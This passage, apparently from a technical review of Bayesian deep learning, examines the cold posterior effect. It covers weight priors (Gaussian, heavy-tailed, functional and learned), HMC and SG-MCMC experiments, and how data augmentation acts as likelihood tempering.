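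A wide network can appear to have learned nothing in plots of single weights, because the information is in the correlations between paired weights. With $M = 1{,}000$, $s = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the slope has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 32 under the prior, but is exactly 1 under the posterior. Each weight still has a posterior variance of about 0.999, and the correlation within each pair is only about 0.001. The thousand small correlations add up to the right slope.

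The measured distance between prior and posterior can mislead in a similar way. In a linear-regression example, *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) shows that the 2-Wasserstein distance between them shrinks to zero as the number of weights grows. Changing the units of the weights changes this distance but not the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Permutations of the hidden units can also make the distribution of a single weight look wide. Rügamer simulated data from a ReLU network with five hidden units and fitted a network of the same size. As the training set grew, the predictions converged to the true function and the uncertainty about the weights disappeared within any one ordering of the units, but the total variance over all orderings stayed constant.

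Kobialka and colleagues sampled the posterior and found strong correlation patterns between weights, even where the individual weights looked like draws from the prior. A method that treats weights as independent cannot represent these correlations, and *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) proves that such a method's approximate posterior can revert to the prior as network width grows.

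### Redundant neurons and balanced layers

A wide ReLU network can divide the output of one hidden unit among several copies of it. Suppose the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 2. A copy with share $\rho$ has both weights multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho}$, so it contributes a fraction $\rho$ of the original output. With shares of 0.25 and 0.75, the copies contribute 1 and 3 times the input, which add up to the original 4. The sum of squared weights stays at 8. The likelihood and the Gaussian prior density are therefore the same for every possible split.

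Kobialka and colleagues derive the posterior distribution of these shares for a network with one hidden layer and $p$ inputs. For a fixed assignment of copies to original units, it is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter $(p+1)/2$. With two copies, every split is equally likely if there is one input, but with 100 inputs each copy's share is usually within 0.1 of one half. This result takes into account the volume of weight space around the set of exact solutions. On the set itself, the parameter is 1/2, which favours lopsided splits. In Rügamer's simulations with five inputs and up to 40 hidden units, the sampled shares closely matched the Dirichlet distribution with parameter $(p+1)/2$.

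A second result covers ReLU networks of any depth, provided they have no biases. Let $W_l$ be the weights of layer $l$ and $d_l$ their number. At T = 1, the quantity

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_l \rVert^2}{s^2} - d_l$$

is the same for every layer. The proof uses the integration by parts behind the configurational temperature, together with the fact that rescaling one layer has the same effect on the output as rescaling another. Since the prior expectation of $\lVert W_l \rVert^2$ is $s^2 d_l$, every layer departs from the prior by the same total amount.

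This keeps large layers close to the prior. A squared length cannot be negative, so if the smallest layer has 16 weights, no layer's squared length can fall more than $16s^2$ below its prior value. In a layer of 256 weights, the average squared weight must be at least 93.75% of the prior variance, whatever the training data. At other temperatures the same argument holds with $Td_l$ in place of $d_l$, so a cold posterior keeps large layers close to the cooled prior.

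### Ten million samples, and a defence of the Gaussian

Kobialka and colleagues checked their theory with unusually large sampling runs. For Airfoil, a regression dataset with 1,503 examples, they ran 10,000 chains and kept 1,000 samples from each. They collected eight million samples for a small classification dataset and one million each for a bicycle-rental dataset and a set of clothing images. The image network was convolutional; the others had four hidden layers of 16 units each.

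Weights in the middle layers had posterior distributions close to their Gaussian prior. Those in the first and last layers often had distributions with several peaks or a much narrower spread, which Kobialka and colleagues attribute partly to biases. In a much smaller network trained on Airfoil, the weight distributions had clearly separated peaks. The larger Airfoil network had fewer than 1,000 weights, slightly fewer than the number of training examples, so weights can stay close to the prior even when there are fewer weights than examples. Kobialka and colleagues call a network overparameterised if it has more hidden units than it needs to represent the function.

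They conclude that the isotropic Gaussian is a principled choice of prior. It is unchanged by sign flips and permutations, favours balanced layers, and fills in the flat directions, so that a wide network's posterior has fewer gaps for a sampler to cross. Width also makes a sampler less likely to get stuck where the gradient vanishes, because in a one-input ReLU network with symmetric weights and $M$ hidden units, the chance that every hidden unit is inactive for a given input is $2^{-M}$. Predictive scores rose only slowly after about 10 to 20 chains.

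The predictions were also good. On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet with standard normal priors and ten chains had 82.7% accuracy and an NLL of 0.515, against 82.2% and 0.534 for a deep ensemble of ten. This is evidence that an $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ prior need not ruin an image classifier. However, the experiment did not compare temperatures or priors, so a colder posterior or a different prior might have done better.

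The symmetry argument also applies to priors other than the Gaussian. Any prior that treats the units of a layer alike is unchanged by permuting them, and an independent Laplace prior with one scale is also unchanged by sign flips. The Gaussian is special in that it is also unchanged by rotations, but these are a symmetry of the linear example and not of ReLU networks in general. Symmetries also do not determine which functions should be probable, which was the objection that Wenzel and colleagues raised.

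Another weakness of the neuron-splitting theory is that it describes the posterior only near the solutions with the smallest weights. Kobialka and colleagues assume that a substantial share of the probability is there, but their linear example makes this doubtful for wide networks. With 1,000 hidden units, unit prior variance and a slope of 1, the smallest solutions have a squared length of 2, while a typical posterior draw has a squared length of about 2,000. Kobialka and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is local and does not determine the full distribution of any weight. The evidence for prior-like weights in deep networks therefore comes mainly from the layer-balance result and the sampling runs.

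## Replacing the isotropic Gaussian prior

If the isotropic Gaussian prior makes networks predict badly at T = 1, a better prior should improve those predictions and reduce the benefit of cooling. Researchers have looked for better priors in the weights of trained networks, in distributions over functions and in other datasets. Several of these priors give better predictions than the Gaussian, but the best temperature has not always moved towards 1. The performance gap between T = 1 and colder posteriors can also close because the new prior makes the colder posteriors worse.

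### Priors modelled on trained weights

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on MNIST, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, then examined the fitted weights. They used SGD without a weight penalty so that no prior would shape the weights.

In both MNIST networks the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted the tails reasonably well. In the ResNet the weights had somewhat heavy tails in the early layers and were almost Gaussian in the later ones. In the convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within each 3 × 3 filter tended to have similar values. In the ResNet this correlation appeared in every layer and grew stronger in later ones.

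Fortuin and colleagues turned these observations into three priors. The Laplace prior with scale $b$ has the density

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{2b}\, e^{-|w|/b},$$

and the Student-t prior with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has

$$p(w) \propto \left(1 + \frac{w^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

They set $\nu = 3$, which gives very heavy tails but a finite variance. The probability that a weight lies more than four standard deviations from zero is about 1 in 16,000 under a Gaussian, 1 in 290 under a Laplace and 1 in 160 under this Student-t.

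The third prior is a Gaussian with correlations inside each filter. Two weights of the same filter at a distance $d$ on the grid have the covariance

$$\sigma^2 e^{-d/\lambda},$$

with $\lambda = 1$, and weights in different filters are independent. Adjacent weights then have a correlation of 0.37 and opposite corners one of 0.06. This makes smooth filters more likely. With $\sigma = 1$, a filter's response to a uniform patch has a variance of 25, against 9 for independent weights, while its response to a checkerboard pattern has a variance of 4.2 instead of 9.

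Trained weights are an imperfect guide to a prior. A histogram that pools a layer's weights can have heavy tails even if each weight is Gaussian, because the variances may differ. Such a histogram could therefore support a Gaussian prior whose variance depends on a weight's position. The weights also come from single fitted networks, and a prior that suits a single network may not suit a posterior average, as Yao suspected of regularisation in general.

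### Heavy tails helped only fully connected networks

Fortuin and colleagues sampled the posteriors for MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 with a cyclical SG-MCMC method similar to that of Wenzel and colleagues. For each prior, dataset and temperature, they ran five chains of 2,700 epochs and kept 250 networks per chain.

In the fully connected network, both heavy-tailed priors gave lower test error and NLL than the Gaussian at T = 1. With these priors, the cold posterior effect disappeared or reversed, and the best temperature was about 1. The pattern held with two to four layers, with other activation functions, and with prior variances four times larger or smaller. Heavy tails improved calibration on FashionMNIST but worsened it on MNIST. Still, these results are good evidence that a poor prior can cause the cold posterior effect in a fully connected network.

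In the small convolutional network, by contrast, all the priors performed much alike at T = 1. Lowering the temperature improved the predictions under the two Gaussian priors and worsened them under the heavy-tailed ones. Heavy tails removed the cold posterior effect here too, but the best predictions still came from a cold posterior with a Gaussian prior.

Part of that decline may occur because a cold posterior tempers the prior along with the likelihood, which narrows some priors much more than others. At temperature $T$, the variance of a Gaussian prior is multiplied by $T$, while the scale of a Laplace prior is multiplied by $T$ and its variance by $T^2$. A Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom becomes a rescaled Student-t with $4/T - 1$ degrees of freedom. At $T = 0.1$ it has 39 degrees of freedom and is nearly Gaussian. At this temperature, the prior variance falls by a factor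 of 10 for the Gaussian, 37 for the Student-t and 100 for the Laplace. A heavy-tailed prior may therefore do badly in a cold posterior because it has become too narrow, and tempering only the likelihood would avoid this narrowing.

On CIFAR-10, the correlated prior improved the ResNet-20 slightly at temperatures near 1 and more clearly at low temperatures, so the cold posterior effect grew. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that the ResNet overfits at very low temperatures and that the correlated prior limits this overfitting. They conclude that the likelihood may cause the effect in such models, although a prior they did not try could still remove it. These runs used augmented images, and the effect almost vanished without augmentation.

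The results for fully connected networks are also more reliable. A standard convergence check, $\hat{R}$, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the chains agree. For the test loss, it was at most 1.007 in the fully connected networks but between 1.11 and 1.13 in the ResNet without augmentation. On nine small regression datasets, T = 1 was best every time and no prior was best overall. However, $\hat{R}$ was between 1.5 and 2.5 there, so those chains had not converged.

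The choice of prior hardly mattered when Fortuin and colleagues replaced the sampler with mean-field variational inference. They suspect the approximation is too restrictive for the prior to have much influence. Cheng and colleagues later compared prior families across several inference methods.

### HMC found small differences between priors

Izmailov and colleagues also compared priors, using HMC at T = 1. They first varied the variance of a Gaussian prior on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, with one chain of 40 samples per setting. Very small variances made the predictions worse, while large ones did little harm. HMC outperformed a network trained by SGD at every variance they tried.

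They offer a possible explanation for this robustness. A large prior variance favours classifiers that make confident predictions, and the likelihood does not counteract this because the network can fit the training labels anyway. Once the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, larger weights cannot change them much. Averaging confident networks that disagree can still give moderate, well-calibrated probabilities. As evidence, they show CIFAR-10 test images for which a single HMC chain alternated between giving the true label a probability near 1 and near 0.

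They then compared three prior families on IMDB, using 80 samples from one chain for each. The priors were a Gaussian with variance 1/40, a mixture of two Gaussians with variances 1/40 and 1/160, and a logistic distribution with variance 1/40, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian.

| Prior | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.317 | 0.025 |
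| Logistic | 0.869 | 0.304 | 0.024 |

With 25,000 test reviews, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.002, so the ranking is weak evidence for any of the three. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture affects which functions are probable much more than the weight prior does.

The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Fortuin and colleagues also found little difference between priors at T = 1 in their convolutional networks. Their clear gain from heavy-tailed priors came in fully connected image classifiers, which Izmailov and colleagues did not include in this comparison. A plausible reason is that a fully connected network has to learn which pixels to combine, and a prior that favors many near-zero weights and a few large ones suits that task. A convolutional layer is already built to combine nearby pixels. Neither study tested this explanation.

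The HMC study also tested milder departures from the Gaussian prior. A weight drawn from a logistic prior lies more than four standard deviations from the mean about 1 time in 700, less often than one drawn from a Laplace or Student-t prior. In the HMC runs on IMDB, T = 1 was already the best temperature under a Gaussian prior, so another prior had no cold posterior effect to remove.

### Choosing the functions first

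All these priors start from a distribution over weights, which determines the distribution over functions. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) start from the functions instead. They choose a Gaussian process that describes plausible functions, then adjust the weight prior until functions drawn from the network resemble draws from that process.

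Let $\psi$ stand for the adjustable settings of the weight prior, such as one variance per layer. Let $f$ be the list of a function's values at a finite set of inputs. The objective is

$$\min_{\psi}\; \max_{\phi}\; \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{GP}}[\phi(f)] - \mathbb{E}_{\psi}[\phi(f)] \Big),$$

where $\phi$ ranges over all functions whose slope is nowhere greater than 1. The inner maximum is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one must move the draws of one distribution to turn them into draws of the other. The algorithm repeats four steps:

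1. Pick some inputs, for CIFAR-10 a random set of 32 training images.
2. Draw functions from the Gaussian process and from the network's prior, and record their values at those inputs.
3. Train a small helper network $\phi$ to give the first group higher values than the second.
4. Change $\psi$ to reduce the difference.

The procedure needs only samples. Fitting by KL divergence would also require the entropy of the network's function distribution, which is hard to estimate. In the paper's comparison, KL-based fits improved for a few iterations and then moved away from the target.

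Tran and colleagues fitted two kinds of prior for image classifiers. The first is a zero-mean Gaussian with a separate variance for each layer. The second is hierarchical and gives each layer's variance an inverse-gamma distribution, so the variances are sampled along with the weights. They compared these with fixed versions, and also tempered the posterior under the fixed $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior, with a temperature tuned by cross-validation. Their networks divide each layer's weighted sum by the square root of its number of inputs, so this $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior does not produce the enormous outputs described earlier.

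The results below are accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. PreResNet-20 is a variant of ResNet-20, and VGG16 is a deep convolutional network without skip connections.

| Prior | LeNet-5 | PreResNet-20 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian, T = 1 | 74.7%, 0.748 | 85.3%, 0.498 | 81.5%, 0.581 |
| Fixed Gaussian, tempered | 74.1%, 0.756 | 87.7%, 0.396 | 82.3%, 0.540 |
| Fitted Gaussian, T = 1 | 75.2%, 0.736 | 86.9%, 0.429 | 83.3%, 0.518 |
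| Fixed hierarchical, T = 1 | 75.2%, 0.721 | 87.3%, 0.409 | 86.0%, 0.435 |
| Fitted hierarchical, T = 1 | 76.5%, 0.695 | 88.2%, 0.381 | 87.0%, 0.413 |

The fitted hierarchical prior at T = 1 beat the tempered Gaussian posterior in all three networks, but the tempered posterior beat the fitted Gaussian prior in PreResNet-20.

Most of the improvement in the two deeper networks came from learning each layer's scale from the data, which does not involve a Gaussian process. In VGG16, the fixed hierarchical prior lowered the NLL from 0.581 to 0.435, and fitting that prior to the Gaussian process lowered the NLL by only another 0.022. This supports the commenter on Yao's post who wanted learned scales. A hierarchical prior differs from the independent Student-t prior of Fortuin and colleagues, which in effect gives every weight its own random variance instead of sharing one across each layer.

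Tran and colleagues conjecture that tempering helps only overparameterised models. On small regression datasets its effect grew with network depth, and in LeNet-5 it made predictions slightly worse. The LeNet-5 result is odd because they chose the temperature by cross-validation, and T = 1 would have been a better choice. They tempered only the posterior under the fixed Gaussian prior, so cooling might also improve predictions under their fitted priors.

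They acknowledge that their choice of target is a weak point. Their Gaussian process uses a kernel that depends on the distance between inputs, and the distance between raw pixel values is a crude measure of how similar two photographs are. Marek and colleagues' confidence prior also acts on a network's outputs, but they designed it to imitate a tempered likelihood.

### Infinite divergences between function distributions

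A more direct method would skip the weight prior and use the Gaussian process itself as the prior in variational inference. The usual objective then contains a KL divergence between two distributions over functions, and this divergence is often infinite.

$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is infinite whenever $q$ gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under $p$. This happens when $q$ is a distribution over the functions of a ReLU network and $p$ is a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel. The network's functions are piecewise linear, while draws from the process are smooth curves, so the process gives probability zero to the set of all functions the network can produce. The problem is easy to overlook because algorithms evaluate the divergence at a limited number of inputs, where it may be finite, whereas the full divergence is the supremum over all finite sets of inputs.

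The divergence stays finite if the prior and the approximate posterior come from the same network. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) derives this from the data processing inequality. Sending two distributions over weights through the same network cannot make them easier to tell apart, so their divergence in function space is at most their divergence in weight space. But this requires a weight prior, which function-space methods were meant to avoid. Tran and colleagues also end up with a weight prior, and they fit it using the Wasserstein distance, which can be finite even when two distributions do not overlap.

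Cinquin and Bamler propose a remedy for Gaussian process priors in *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024). They linearise the network, so that its functions also have a Gaussian distribution, and add a small constant $\gamma$ to the variance of both distributions in every direction. In one direction, two Gaussians with the same mean and a variance ratio of $r$ have the divergence

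$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r - 1 - \log r\right).$$

Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the network cannot vary in that direction. Then $r = 0$ and the divergence is infinite. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the ratio becomes 0.01/1.01 and the divergence is 1.8. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, the divergence is 4.1, so the penalty depends on a constant that the user has to choose. Unlike the standard variational objective, this objective is also no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

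### Learning the prior from other datasets

One can learn a prior from other data instead of designing it. This is consistent with Bayes' rule as long as the likelihood excludes those data.

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, build a prior from a pre-trained network. They start with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, continue training for a few epochs, and fit a Gaussian to the weights that SGD visits. Its covariance combines a separate variance for each weight with a low-rank part that captures the main directions in which the weights vary together. They rescale this Gaussian and use it as the prior for a new task, such as CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The new output layer gets an isotropic Gaussian prior.

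On CIFAR-100, the learned covariance consistently beat an isotropic one around the same learned mean, so the benefit did not come only from starting near good weights. Performance rose steeply with the number of directions in the low-rank part, then levelled off. Moving the weights along the leading directions raised the CIFAR-10 test loss much less than moving them in random directions.

The rescaling multiplies the covariance by a number $\lambda$ of at least 1, chosen on held-out data. For a Gaussian, this is the same as raising the temperature of the pre-training posterior to $\lambda$ before using it as a prior. Without the rescaling, the prior would be far too narrow, because ImageNet contains a lot of evidence about a different task. Setting $\lambda$ too small hurt accuracy much more than setting it too large.

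In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) learn a prior from many related datasets. Their method has to approximate a posterior for each dataset quickly, so it trains helper networks that turn every data point into an artificial observation, with its own noise level, for each hidden layer. Given these observations, each layer's posterior is that of a Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact formula. The method samples the first layer's weights, uses them to compute the second layer's inputs, and continues layer by layer to the output. Training adjusts the helper networks and the prior together to predict held-out points well and keep the approximate posteriors accurate.

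The learned priors are still Gaussian, but with free means and correlations among the weights into each unit. Functions drawn from them closely resembled the training functions, including sawtooth waves and step functions, and a version trained on MNIST produced many recognisable digits. Gaussian weight priors can thus represent very specific beliefs about functions. The isotropic Gaussian is restrictive mainly because it has zero means, equal variances and no correlations.

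Rochussen and Fortuin then ran six inference methods, including MFVI and HMC, under a standard prior and a learned one. They tested them on three kinds of synthetic function and on predicting rainfall around Switzerland, with no observations from Switzerland itself. The learned prior almost always improved the predictions, but large differences between the methods remained, so accurate inference still matters even with a good prior.

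This set-up nearly meets the conditions of the theorem that favours T = 1, because the test datasets resemble draws from the prior. It would be a good place to test whether the cold posterior effect disappears, but the experiments did not vary the temperature.

A learned prior can overfit when there are few datasets. Rochussen and Fortuin trained models to predict the age of abalone (a shellfish) using one dataset of males and one of females, then tested them on infants. The best model had 80% of its prior trainable and the rest fixed at standard values, while a fully trainable prior overfitted. In a cell-biology task with ten training datasets, making 50% of the prior trainable worked best. The method does not help when only one dataset is available, as is usual in experiments on the cold posterior effect.

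### Priors and temperature in Q-learning

van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, looked for the cold posterior effect in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In Q-learning, a network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. After receiving a reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, the agent can compare its old estimate with a newer one. In the simplest version the difference is

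$$Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

called the temporal difference error. Bayesian versions usually assume that these errors are normal and give the weights a Gaussian prior. To explore, the agent draws a network from the posterior and acts for a while as if that network were right.

The agents did better at lower temperatures, although a cold posterior understates uncertainty and so might be expected to harm exploration. Van der Vaart and colleagues tested T = 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, without data augmentation, on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and on Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration. Each agent ran ten chains in parallel, so at T = 0 it was an ensemble of MAP estimates. Lowering the temperature helped even in Breakout, the game on which the researchers had tuned the other settings at T = 1.

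That last result is hard to interpret. With a Gaussian likelihood and prior, cooling is equivalent to multiplying both variances by $T$. The tuning had already searched over both scales, in a range that included the equivalents of $T = 0.5$, $0.1$ and $0.01$. If cooler agents still did better, the 90-trial search probably missed the best scales, or the sampler worked less well with small scales. Unlike in supervised learning, each agent also collects its own data, so the temperature with the highest reward may not give the most accurate predictions.

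As in the fully connected image classifiers, the weights of trained Q-networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them better. Van der Vaart and colleagues therefore tried a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation as the tuned Gaussian. They also learned a flexible prior with 11 parameters for each layer from the weights of agents trained on tasks other than MinAtar. At T = 1 the Laplace prior outperformed the Gaussian, and the learned prior did better still, almost closing the gap to T = 0 in three of the four games. The choice of prior made little difference at T = 0, so the gap narrowed because the T = 1 agents improved.

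The likelihood was also wrong. Van der Vaart and colleagues collected 8,192 temporal difference errors from a trained agent in each of 19 environments and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test rejected both the normal and the logistic distribution in every environment. With so many observations, it detects even small departures, but the plots also show that the error distributions have very different shapes across environments, even after rescaling.

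Van der Vaart and colleagues then gave agents the learned prior and a likelihood fitted to the errors of a trained agent in the same game. The T = 1 agents beat the T = 0 agents in every game except Asterix, where neither learned anything. The researchers conclude that a realistic likelihood removes the cold posterior effect. However, all these agents scored well below agents with the learned prior and the ordinary Gaussian likelihood, so the effect disappeared mainly because the T = 0 agents got much worse. The fitted likelihood has a sharp peak, which makes optimisation difficult. It also describes the errors at the end of training, whereas a new agent's errors are much more spread out.

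## Data augmentation and the cold posterior effect

In image classifiers, the cold posterior effect usually shrinks or vanishes when researchers train on the original images, without randomly flipped and shifted copies. The best-known evidence comes from the HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues, who conclude that the effect is "largely an artifact of data augmentation". Later researchers explained how augmentation could cause the effect, but also found cases where that explanation fails.

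### Sixty million epochs at T = 1

Izmailov and colleagues used no data augmentation because HMC needs the exact posterior density at every step, and random crops and flips would make it noisy. They also replaced batch normalisation in the ResNet-20 with a layer that treats each image separately. To divide the work evenly over 512 processors, they trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The prior variance was 1/5.

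They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for an ensemble of 720 networks. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps on the full training set, or about an hour. The whole run used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

The chains agreed better on predictions than on weights. The convergence measure $\hat{R}$, ideally 1, was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also below 1.1 for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one, which suggests that a single chain already found most of the variety that improves predictions. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule out that the chains missed a region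 containing most of the posterior probability.

At T = 1, HMC had better accuracy and log-likelihood than every alternative tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB. Its negative log-likelihood was already 0.331 in a preliminary CIFAR-10 run of only 50 iterations. The table below gives accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10-C, a version with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. SGLD (stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics) is the simplest SG-MCMC sampler.

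| Method | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| MFVI | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The SGD network in this comparison also trained without augmentation, which puts it at a disadvantage. With augmentation, the SGD baseline of Wenzel and colleagues reached 92.2% on the same benchmark, higher than any result in the table. The HMC result therefore shows that the T = 1 posterior can beat SGD when neither uses augmentation, but not that T = 1 gives the best classifier possible with this dataset.

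Izmailov and colleagues did not vary the temperature in their CIFAR-10 runs with HMC. On IMDB, they ran one chain of 40 samples at each temperature, and T = 1 predicted best. The posterior at T = 1 also beat a deep ensemble, although calibration error was slightly better at lower temperatures. Their evidence that augmentation causes the cold posterior effect in images comes from a different experiment, described below.

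### Corrupted images

HMC did worst of all on corrupted images. Its 720 networks lost to a single SGD network on most types of corruption, even though they beat it by six points on ordinary test images.

To study this on a smaller scale, Izmailov and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST and added random noise to the test digits. The methods were about equally accurate on clean digits, but as the noise grew, the accuracy of HMC at T = 1 fell much faster than that of SGD. At one noise level, a single SGD network classified nearly 60% of the digits correctly, and a single HMC sample only about 20%. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.001 closed the gap, but changing the prior scale at T = 1 did not.

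They suggest that each network drawn at T = 1 fits the training data less well than an SGD solution does. Averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. A more specific explanation is that cooling the whole posterior shrinks the spread of the unconstrained border-pixel weights discussed earlier.

Izmailov and colleagues expect cooling to help on CIFAR-10-C too, but did not test this. The MNIST result shows that a temperature can be right for ordinary test data and wrong for altered inputs. That result did not involve augmentation, so correcting how a model handles augmentation would not remove this reason for cooling.

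### Switching augmentation off

Izmailov and colleagues reran the original SG-MCMC code on CIFAR-10 to find out why their results differed from those of Wenzel and colleagues. They tested it with and without data augmentation, using either batch normalisation or its replacement, at T = 1 and T = 0.1.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
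|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Replacement | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Replacement | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior helped when the network was trained with data augmentation and hurt when it was trained without it, whichever normalisation the network used. Batch normalisation, the other feature of the original experiment that does not fit Bayes' rule, therefore does not explain the cold posterior effect.

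The table also shows that, with batch normalisation, augmentation raises accuracy by half a point at T = 1 but by six points at T = 0.1. A sampler at T = 1 therefore gets almost none of the benefit that makes augmentation standard practice. The best classifier in the table uses both augmentation and a temperature below 1.

However, two temperatures are too few to locate an optimum. Cooling slightly raised accuracy in Wenzel and colleagues' test without augmentation or batch normalisation, but in the rerun accuracy fell by more than three points at T = 0.1. The only finding common to both experiments is that cooling brings no large benefit without augmentation.

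Augmentation cannot explain the IMDB result, since Wenzel and colleagues did not augment the reviews. With the default settings of the same code, Izmailov and colleagues obtained 85.5% accuracy and an NLL of 0.35 at T = 1, much better than the 81% and 0.45 that they cite from a graph in the original paper. They do not explain the difference, but it weakens the IMDB result as evidence for a cold posterior effect without augmentation.

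### Each copy counts for a fraction of an observation

Kapoor and colleagues explain why augmentation favours cooling. Suppose every image has $K$ versions, one of which may be the original, and let $\ell_{ij}(w)$ be the probability that the network gives to the true label on version $j$ of image $i$. Each time the sampler uses the image, it picks one version at random and computes the gradient as if that version were the image in the dataset. Averaged over these random choices, the gradient of the log posterior is

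$$\nabla_w \log p(w) + \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i,j} \nabla_w \log \ell_{ij}(w).$$

A factor of $1/K$ in front of a log-likelihood is the same as a power of $1/K$ on the likelihood itself. If the steps are small, the sampler therefore converges to

$$p_{\text{aug}}(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(w) \Big[\prod_{i,j} \ell_{ij}(w)\Big]^{1/K}.$$

This is a likelihood-tempered posterior for the enlarged dataset of $nK$ images, at temperature $K$. Augmentation thus produces a warm posterior, in which each version of an image counts as $1/K$ of an observation. Variational inference has the same target, because its gradient also averages over the versions while the KL term keeps its full weight.

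Suppose an image has four versions, the original and three augmented copies, and two weight settings, A and B, differ only in their predictions on the original. There, A gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.6. Without augmentation, this image favours A by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. With augmentation, the factor is only $1.5^{1/4}$, or about 1.11, because the log-likelihood is averaged over the four versions and A and B make identical predictions on three of them. Tempering the likelihood at T = 1/4 restores the factor of 1.5.

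Now suppose that A is better by the same margin on all four versions. The image then favours A by a factor of 1.5 with or without augmentation, so averaging the loss does not weaken the evidence. Tempering at T = 1/4 raises the factor to $1.5^4$, about 5.1, as if four people had each labelled one version and given the same answer, although only one person labelled the original photograph.

Augmentation therefore softens the likelihood more when the network's predictions for the different versions of an image agree less. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate one extreme with a Gaussian process in which the versions lie so far apart that their outputs are independent. The fit to the original data is then exactly the fit at a temperature of $K$, and it becomes vaguer as the number of versions $K$ rises from one to four and then ten. At the other extreme, if every augmentation returns the original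 image, no correction is needed and T = 1/K would count each label $K$ times. Kapoor and colleagues therefore do not recommend T = 1/K as a general rule.

The correction is also exact only for a likelihood-tempered posterior. A cold posterior at T = 1/4 restores the full weight of each version but cuts the variance of a Gaussian prior to a quarter. Recovering the Bayes posterior on the enlarged dataset would require first multiplying the prior variance by four.

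### Wilder augmentation, colder posteriors

Kapoor and colleagues first tested this account on a toy problem with two classes of points in one quadrant of the plane. They reflected the points across the two axes to get four versions of each. HMC samples from $p_{\text{aug}}$ fitted the training points worse than samples from the ordinary posterior did, and tempering at T = 0.1 gave a nearly perfect fit. However, T = 0.25 is enough to make each version count as one observation. At T = 0.1 each version counts as two and a half, so part of the improvement came from treating the labels as more certain than Bayes' rule would.

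They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Augmentation worsened the fit to the original training images over a wide range of temperatures, as the derivation predicts. The temperature with the best test NLL depended on the kind of augmentation. It was about 1 with horizontal or vertical flips alone, which give two versions of each image. It was between 0.01 and 0.1 with random crops, or with crops and flips together, and 0.0001 or lower with AugMix, which chains and blends many different distortions.

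The order matches the prediction, and the sizes are roughly right. Shifting an image by up to four pixels in each direction gives 9 × 9 = 81 positions, and flipping doubles this to 162. If all these versions were independent, the best temperature would be 1/162, or about 0.006. The measured optimum is higher, as expected, because an image shifted by one pixel is almost identical to the original.

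This dependence on augmentation type is the best evidence for the undercounting account, because a bad weight prior would not explain why the optimal temperature changes when only the augmentation is changed. Kapoor and colleagues also tried Gaussian priors of several scales at T = 1, and none matched the accuracy of the tempered posterior.

### What a correlated copy is worth

The derivation shows how much weight each augmented copy receives, but not how much it should receive. In *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022) treat this as a problem of repeated measurement. Ten blood-pressure readings from one patient carry less information than single readings from ten patients, and statisticians have long modelled the correlation between readings from the same patient. Bachmann and colleagues model the correlation between augmented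 copies in the same way.

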